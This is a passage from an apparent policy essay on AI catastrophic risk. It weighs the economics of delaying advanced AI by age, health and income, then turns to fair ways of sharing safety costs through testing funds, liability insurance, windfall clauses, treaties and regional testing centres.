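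In the first row, every 10% rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are, which economists call log utility. Under this assumption, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in return for enormous wealth. In the second row, life today scores 6 out of a possible 7. Extinction would lose all 6 points, while even infinite wealth could add only 1, so people should stop after a few years. Both assumptions are standard in economics, and nobody has observed how people would feel if they were 55 times as rich.

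Medical progress from AI weakens the case for stopping its development early. Extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the years extinction would take away, so they need not lose their value as people get richer. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life, a one-off gamble on it would lengthen lives on average as long as the risk of extinction was below 50%.

Jones's later paper is about how much to spend on reducing the risk. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million when it judges safety rules. Platypus Economics gives airbags as an example of a bargain by this standard. They cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. By the same standard, cutting each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces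 in a year. A cut of a tenth of a point would be worth $10,000 per person.

These sums are far larger than anything governments now spend on AI safety. They show what a given cut in risk would be worth, but nobody knows how much that cut would cost. According to Gan, Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Developers would pay such a tax first and probably pass part of it on to customers.

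### One year's delay

Jones's model averages over people who would choose different delays. Someone who expects to live another 60 years has time to wait for safer AI, but someone with a fatal illness may not live to see it. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose AI will end ordinary mortality if it succeeds and kill everyone if it fails. The chance of failure is 10% now and would fall to 9% after another year of safety work. A person whose yearly chance of dying is m reaches the good outcome with probability 0.90 if AI arrives now, or (1 − m) × 0.91 if it arrives in a year.

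| Yearly chance of death | AI now | AI in a year | Better for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% | Wait |
| 1.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | No difference |
| 5% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Don't wait |

In the United States, these are roughly the death rates of people in their mid-twenties, in their early sixties and at about age 80. A serious illness can raise a 30-year-old's death rate from the one in the first row to the one in the last.

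About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay could mean losing up to 62 million lives that successful AI would have saved. If that delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would prevent about 80 million expected deaths and so save more lives than it lost. But most of those who died waiting would be old or ill, and nobody could compensate them afterwards.

### Bostrom on age, health and income

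The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk critics object to, has now written about the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch increases life expectancy whenever

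(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can be better than either choice. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

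or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. A person with 60 years left should want to wait about four years, and one with 40 years left about eight months. Someone with 20 years left should not want to wait at all.

However, the formula exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It treats 40 remaining years of life as a 2.5% chance of dying every year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people die late in life. With realistic death rates, the eight months in this example would become several years.

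Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a company has built such a system, when researchers can test it. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for a few months or a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

He argues that poor or miserable people should prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, the best delay becomes even shorter.

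This argument depends on poor people getting the treatments, and Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and only a one-in-ten chance of getting treatment that would extend her life to 1,400 years. Success would then give her an average of 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 77%. If she has no chance of treatment and AI improves nothing else for her, she should not accept any risk.

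The view that a life is complete at about 70, and that further years add little, would favour much longer delays, because early AI would then endanger the young while offering the old almost nothing. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

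People may also want something other than what would lengthen their own lives. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people may want AI sooner for their parents' sake. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, and he finds the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances.

### If AI does not end mortality, or future people count

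Young and old disagree much less about delay if successful AI leaves death rates as they are. Suppose a one-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. For an 80-year-old with ten years left, that adds a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to her expected life. If she dies during the delay, AI would not have saved her, so she loses only a year of whatever comforts it would have brought. She should accept the delay unless those comforts are worth more to her than five weeks of life. A person with 60 years left gains more, about seven months, but both may now prefer to wait.

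Counting future generations changes the result far more. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. At that number, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 10¹⁴ lives, over a million times the 62 million deaths during a year of delay. Even a delay of centuries could be worthwhile, as long as nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime.

Bostrom originally planned to cover this view as well, but he says in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left it out because the text was already too long. When a reader objected that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration, he replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not defend its standpoint as the correct one overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

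The people who decide when to launch an AI system may give little weight to the long term. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should. Better safety methods might therefore lead such an actor to launch a system that is still too dangerous for everyone else. For example, a 75-year-old head of state or chief executive who hopes for a cure for ageing has a personal reason to launch sooner.

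### Poorer countries and safety rules

Growth matters most to the poorest people. In Jones's model with a ceiling on well-being, the best time to stop running AI is when a person's consumption reaches 1.6 times today's average, whatever they start with. Someone who consumes a fifth of the average should therefore want to run AI for about 21 years and accept a 19% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.5 years and 4% for someone at the average. This assumes that the poorer person's own income grows by 10% a year. If the growth goes to other people, she bears the risk without the rise in income.

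Poorer countries have reason to fear safety rules that rich ones write. Such rules could delay new models, or make each market so expensive to enter that companies ignore the small ones. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that high public debt leaves many governments little money to build their own AI industry, but that they can still gain by adopting the technology. A rule that holds up imports would then block the option they can afford.

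Slowing the development of the most advanced models would do less harm than blocking imports of existing ones. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that these could still transform medicine and the economy. A school in Malawi that has no AI tutor can benefit from an old model. But a slowdown would make the school wait longer for better models it could afford, because new models tend to start out expensive and get cheaper later.

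The reply to the development objection is that poorer countries also lose most from unsafe imports. They are often slower to discover a fault, as Orembo's account of weak regulators and courts suggests, and have less money to repair the damage. Suppose a company offers a diagnostic system that would save lives if it worked, but has a 20% chance of a fault that would kill 2,000 people a year until somebody noticed. A six-month check would find any fault but would delay a system that works.

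| | Rich country | Poor country | Poor country with very few doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives a working system saves each year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Time to notice a fault without the check | 3 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| Expected lives lost by waiting | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Expected lives saved by the check | 100 | 800 | 800 |

The rich country should skip the check because its hospitals would soon notice the fault. The first poor country badly needs the check. In the second, where the system would replace no doctors, people would lose more from the wait than they would gain from the check. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the objection can be right about one country and the reply right about another, even a neighbouring one. If inspectors could finish in two months, 400 people in the second poor country would die because of the wait instead of 1,200, and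 the check would be worth making there too.

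## How could the costs and the protection be shared fairly?

A company that releases or withholds an AI system is deciding for people it will never meet. Under conventional risk analysis, it would add up the gains and losses regardless of who bears them. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so sending in the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it is unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

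He presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, then asks what conditions override this presumption. Since hardly any risk benefits everyone who bears it, he judges the whole system of risks and benefits. A woman who lives beside a factory may never buy what it makes, but she may use goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's town.

A social system of risk-taking can leave everyone better off and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows exposing someone to a risk only within a system that is both "equitable" and good for that person.

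Under this rule, an AI company would have to justify the risk to each person it exposes, including the farmer who has no phone. It could reduce her risk or ensure she gets more of the benefit, but she would also be entitled to a fair share of what the system produces. A few companies that expose billions of people and keep most of the gains would break the rule, even if everyone ended up slightly better off.

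Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it is hard to apply because he does not define "equitable" or say what counts as part of a system. If a company can count every benefit the farmer gets from modern industry, including vaccines and lorries, almost any release will satisfy the rule. It seems fairer to count only the risks and benefits of AI.

### Consent, compensation and hypothetical agreement

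Requiring actual consent would give each of eight billion people a veto. Hansson objects that people would block one another, creating "a society of stalemates". Governments can consent for their citizens by signing treaties, but that does little for people whose government had no part in the negotiations or does not represent them.

Compensating everyone for the risk of an AI release could cost more than the leading developers together earn in a year. Suppose a release gives everyone a one-in-a-million chance of death. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so each person would be owed $10. The total would be $80 billion, while the leading developers earn about $70 billion a year. The company could pay less by offering people only what they would accept, since someone who lives on $3 a day might settle for 50 cents, but endangering poor people would then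 cost the least. If the risk is extinction, the company would have to pay before the release, because no one would survive to be paid.

Contractualists ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Suppose a release makes 99% of people better off by 10 and the other 1% worse off by 500. Someone who doesn't know which group she will be in can expect to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. The economist John Harsanyi would have her accept. The philosopher John Rawls, writing about the basic institutions of society, would have her consider the worst position she might end up in, so she would refuse. Hansson objects that the rule for handling risk determines the answer and the imagined agreement adds nothing.

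In another version of contractualism, associated with T. M. Scanlon, the right principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. Its supporters disagree about whether to consider people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. In the example, everyone expects to gain beforehand, so nobody has a complaint until the outcome is known, when 1% of people have a very serious one. With AI, some people can complain even beforehand, because the odds differ from person to person. If the farmer's chance of being in the unlucky group is 5%, she can expect to lose 15.5.

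### Dividing a $100 million fund

Suppose governments set up a $100 million fund to test frontier models. They could split the cost according to each country's contribution to the risk, its ability to pay or the benefit it receives. A country's share of the largest known AI computing clusters roughly measures its contribution, and its national income measures its ability to pay. If the fund makes everyone equally safer and every life counts the same, each country's benefit is proportional to its population. The shares of income and population below are approximate.

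| Rule | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: computing power | $75 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| Ability to pay: GDP at market exchange rates | $26 million | $17 million | $57 million |
| Ability to pay: GDP adjusted for local prices | $15 million | $20 million | $65 million |
| Benefit: population | $4 million | $17 million | $79 million |

The American share falls so sharply because the United States has three-quarters of the computing power, about a quarter of the world's income and only 4% of its people. China's share hardly moves because China has a similar proportion of all three. The rest of the world would pay about eight times as much under the population rule as under the computing rule. India would owe about $18 million by population but only $3 million to $4 million by GDP at market rates.

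Under each rule, the shares depend on the measure chosen. Adjusting GDP for local prices makes China's economy larger than America's, but a testing fund buys chips and hires engineers at world prices, so market exchange rates are probably the better guide. If benefit means willingness to pay, as in the usual economic theory, the shares would depend more on income than on population. If it means what people gain from AI rather than from the tests, the United States would pay much more than $4 million.

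Computing power is an imperfect measure of contribution because a cluster in Virginia may be serving a bank in São Paulo. One solution is to bill companies. Five American cloud companies control about 70% of global AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). They would owe $70 million, or $14 million each on average, and could pass some of it on to the bank. Expert opinion also supports charging AI developers. Saeri and colleagues conclude from their survey that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility, and that others should add to their protection rather than replace it.

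Hansson's principle counts against dividing the cost by population, which would charge most of it to people who get least from AI and had no part in building it. The principle is less clear on whether to charge by contribution to the danger or by ability to pay. Charging by contribution gives developers a reason to be careful, if the charge rises with the danger they create. Charging by ability to pay protects a poor country that builds a few data centres. Governments could combine the two. If computing power and GDP had equal weight, the United States would pay $50.5 million of a $100 million cost, China $16 million and everyone else $33.5 million.

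### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators have argued over rules for sharing costs fairly for more than 30 years. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty but owe different amounts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding emissions targets only for industrialised countries. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a proposal to apply an overhauled version of the principle to AI and climate change.

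The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains the fullest proposal for AI safety. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. A country's duties would depend on its level of development, technological capacity and ability to govern AI. The leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a right to supervise. To help poorer countries take part, development banks could set up special AI funds, issue bonds, and forgive some debt when a country meets targets for building its own expertise.

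The proposal's main weakness is that it gives no formula, and the division of costs depends almost entirely on the formula. The Kyoto Protocol put China among the developing countries, which had no binding targets. A similar list for AI would exempt China even though it has the second-largest share of computing power. Including technological capacity should prevent that, but China's government would then have to accept a larger bill than one based on its income per person. The report from the World Internet Conference acknowledges that the principle so far has no place in the governance of AI, and complains that developing countries bear heavy compliance costs while having hardly any influence on decisions.

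A principle between states can also gain legal force within them. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, finds that national courts increasingly use the climate version of the principle to interpret their own governments' duties. Courts could hardly do the same for AI until governments had signed an agreement for them to interpret.

Climate finance is a discouraging precedent. In 2009, rich countries promised to provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that target in 2022, and more than two-thirds of the public money that year came as loans. If a poor country had to borrow to test AI models, it would pay interest to protect itself from a danger that others had created.

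AI finance is starting from a weaker promise. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, António Guterres called in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. But the financing options the United Nations put before its General Assembly in 2025 were voluntary, so companies would not have to contribute.

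### What vaccine sharing suggests

Money may not help much if others have already claimed what it is meant to buy. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. By then, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine. Rich countries had reserved most of the early supply, and then India, home to COVAX's main supplier, restricted exports during its own outbreak.

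Access to AI models that find software flaws could follow the same pattern if developers choose the first users only after building a model. A fairer arrangement would reserve early access in advance for hospitals and power companies in poorer countries. It would also have to bind the developer's government, since a contract with the developer offers little protection if officials can forbid the service abroad.

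Sharing the protection does not always require sharing the model. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug discovery system that could also design toxins. A few approved researchers could run it under controls while everybody got the medicines. In the same way, one trusted team could look for flaws in the records software that African clinics use and send the fixes to its makers. The clinics would have to trust the team to check their software as well as that of richer users.

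### Liability and compulsory insurance

Another approach is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends copying the rules for nuclear power. Liability for catastrophic AI events would be strict, so a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. It would also be exclusive to the developer, so victims could claim without working out whether a supplier or customer was also at fault. The liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance to cover it.

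The insurance matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it will spend far too little on prevention. If it must buy $200 billion of cover, a fair premium is about $200 million a year. An insurer that charges careful companies less gives the developer a reason to be careful. The developer pays the premium and probably passes some of it on to its customers.

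In the example, four-fifths of the damage would still fall on victims or taxpayers. Nuclear cover also falls short of the possible damage. American reactor operators have pooled cover of roughly $16 billion, while the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. The American pool's rule that all operators must contribute after a serious accident at any reactor would be useful for AI, because it gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. Although no such scheme can compensate anyone after an extinction, having to pay a premium can make a company more careful beforehand.

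Insurers will change a developer's behaviour only if they can measure its risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. This helps the victims of ordinary failures, but insurers may be covering AI without having priced the risk. With so little data on catastrophes, they may charge too little. Competition makes this worse, because the insurer that most underestimates the risk tends to offer the lowest price and win the contract.

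Liability claims also need evidence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many laboratories disclose too little about their tests and safety measures for anyone to establish who is liable. They propose documentation rules that draw on those in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care.

A patient in Nairobi might also have to sue in California, under a law her own parliament did not write, over a model she cannot inspect. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that even the more tractable kinds of AI risk become much harder to govern across borders. When harm is slow and spread over many countries, governments and companies may each leave it to others to act. An insurance fund that paid foreign victims directly, on proof of injury, would help her more than a right to sue. No major government seems to require frontier developers to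 carry insurance against catastrophe, for victims at home or abroad.

### Sharing a windfall

Liability transfers money only when something goes wrong, but the Windfall Clause, which Seger and colleagues describe, would transfer it when one company makes extremely large profits from AI. A company that adopts the clause binds itself to give away a meaningful portion of its profits in any year when those profits exceed a large fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. A separate body would distribute the money to charities, infrastructure projects or governments.

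The clause's trigger, 1% of world output, is now about $1.2 trillion. The leading developers' combined revenue, before any costs, is around 6% of that, so the clause will not pay for testing next year's models. If one firm made $1.5 trillion and owed 20% of everything above the trigger, it would give away $60 billion.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, see an advantage in the delay, because people are more willing to promise gains they don't have yet. They also think such promises are more likely to hold. The second claim seems optimistic, because a promise that costs a firm nothing today can become very expensive, and by then the firm would have the money to fight it in court or lobby for a law that cancels it.

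OpenAI's history suggests how this could happen. The company once capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% in exchange. That stake could still pay for a great deal, but nobody in Malawi has a claim on it. No leading developer appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause itself.

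Governments could tax AI profits without waiting for volunteers. But most of the profits arise in the United States, and Congress would probably spend the revenue on Americans. Seger and colleagues also point out that sharing profits is different from sharing decisions. A country could receive a large payment each year and still have no say over the next AI release.

### A framework convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for a Canadian research centre, want a treaty that covers benefits, risks and decisions together. Governments would first agree on general aims and then negotiate separate protocols on particular subjects, as they have done for climate change. One protocol could share the gains from AI and another could deal with catastrophic risks. The safety protocol would restrict AI systems by how dangerous they are:

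| Risk to the world | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international rules needed |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until better safeguards exist |

Developers would pay to meet the licensing standards, and member governments would presumably fund the laboratory. To decide how much risk is tolerable, negotiators could look at other industries. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe damage to the reactor core below one in 10,000 a year.

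The flexible structure is also the main weakness. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to negotiate the safety protocol early because the danger is urgent and all countries share an interest in avoiding it. They say this need not delay the other protocols. But rich countries could sign the safety protocol and then lose interest in sharing benefits, by which time poorer countries would have given up their best bargaining position.

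The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoided this by putting both halves in one agreement. Developing countries got extra time to phase out the harmful chemicals, and richer countries contribute to a fund that pays developing countries' agreed additional costs. The treaty also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on that help. Every country has ratified it. The ozone negotiators had an easier task, since companies soon found substitutes for the chemicals and no government thought refrigerants would determine which country became the dominant power.

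Nobody has begun to negotiate a convention like the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose. The only binding international treaty on AI so far is the Council of Europe's, which opened for signature in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the treaty places no duties specific to general-purpose models on the eight jurisdictions in the paper's sample that negotiated or signed it.

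The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a danger threshold. Its 22 original signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, also wanted countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China did not sign it.

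### Rwanda's offer

Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a discussion at the UN General Assembly that his country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing for the region and help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems themselves. He said most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years, and that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial", the Rwandan news site KT Press reported. A government without that capacity could take part in every meeting and still have to rely on a developer's account of what its model does.

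Sharing a centre makes sense because much of the cost is fixed. If a laboratory needs $20 million a year for engineers and computing power, each of the 54 African countries would pay that much for its own, but only about $370,000 a year for an equal share of one. AI chips also often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries, relative to income per person, according to the World Internet Conference report. Pooling saves less on language tests, because a system checked in Amharic still has to be checked in Hausa.

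Orembo would put the centre under the African Union, which could build on its existing AI strategy and data policy. She also wants to include civil society groups, because they often encounter harm before it appears in official reports. An African Union institute would be slower to set up than a Rwandan one but easier for some governments to trust. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory and is unlikely to send its hospital data to Kigali. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a global hub as well, modelled on the UN's network for climate technology, to coordinate technical help.

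African governments, donors or a levy on developers could pay for such a centre, but getting access to the models may be harder than finding the money. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, cannot compel companies to hand over their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as relying on developers' goodwill. Rwanda has much less than Britain to offer developers in exchange for access.

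Still, a regional centre could do a lot of useful work without special access. It could buy the translation service a local hospital uses, or the credit-scoring service a local bank uses, and test it on local patients' questions or local borrowers. That would catch many of the failures that worry Orembo, though not a hidden ability to help design a virus. The centre would depend on testers elsewhere to share their findings about the more dangerous abilities.

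So far, the sharing is mostly among rich countries. Britain has said it will work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), Britain and Norway commit to explore sharing their best methods for testing and evaluation. Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes and has a scheme for supervising new AI applications, but Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems.

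### No test, no sale

A group of 20 larger countries may be able to influence a developer that can ignore one small country. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and South Africa to act together with members of the European Union. These countries would admit AI models to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Developers would pay for the tests, but customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices or wait longer for releases.

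Suppose safety tests cost a developer $200 million and each country's market is worth $40 million a year in profit. If one country demands the tests, the developer will leave. If ten do, leaving would lose it $400 million a year, so it will probably comply. Other countries may then benefit for free, because a model made safer for Brazil is likely to be safer in Bolivia too.

The European Union already does part of this. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers that offer the most capable models there to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). South Africa's president signed the September call for mandatory tests, but his country had no rules aimed at general-purpose models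 when *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveyed it. Its government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April.

A country gains little by threatening to close its market if it needs the product more than the seller needs that market. An adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* warns that the American and Chinese governments may restrict access to their models for strategic reasons. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, asked, "Are your factories going to still run?" Local data centres and openly released models would provide some protection, though they would not match the best American systems.

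These limits favour modest demands. A developer is more likely to accept a two-month test than a ban, and Washington is less likely to retaliate over the test. Each government in the coalition also needs a reason to stay if a developer offers it early access in return for leaving. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should appeal to these countries' national interests and put less hope in global governance. Testing can serve both national interests and the common interest in safety, since a health minister may support it just to learn whether a diagnostic system works in her own hospitals.

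Countries outside the coalition would benefit less from tests that covered only its members' languages and institutions. The members could publish their results and let a centre like Rwanda's add its own tests to the list that developers must pass. At $500,000 per language, a thorough check of a medical translation system in 20 African languages would cost $10 million, adding 5% to the $200 million bill in the example.
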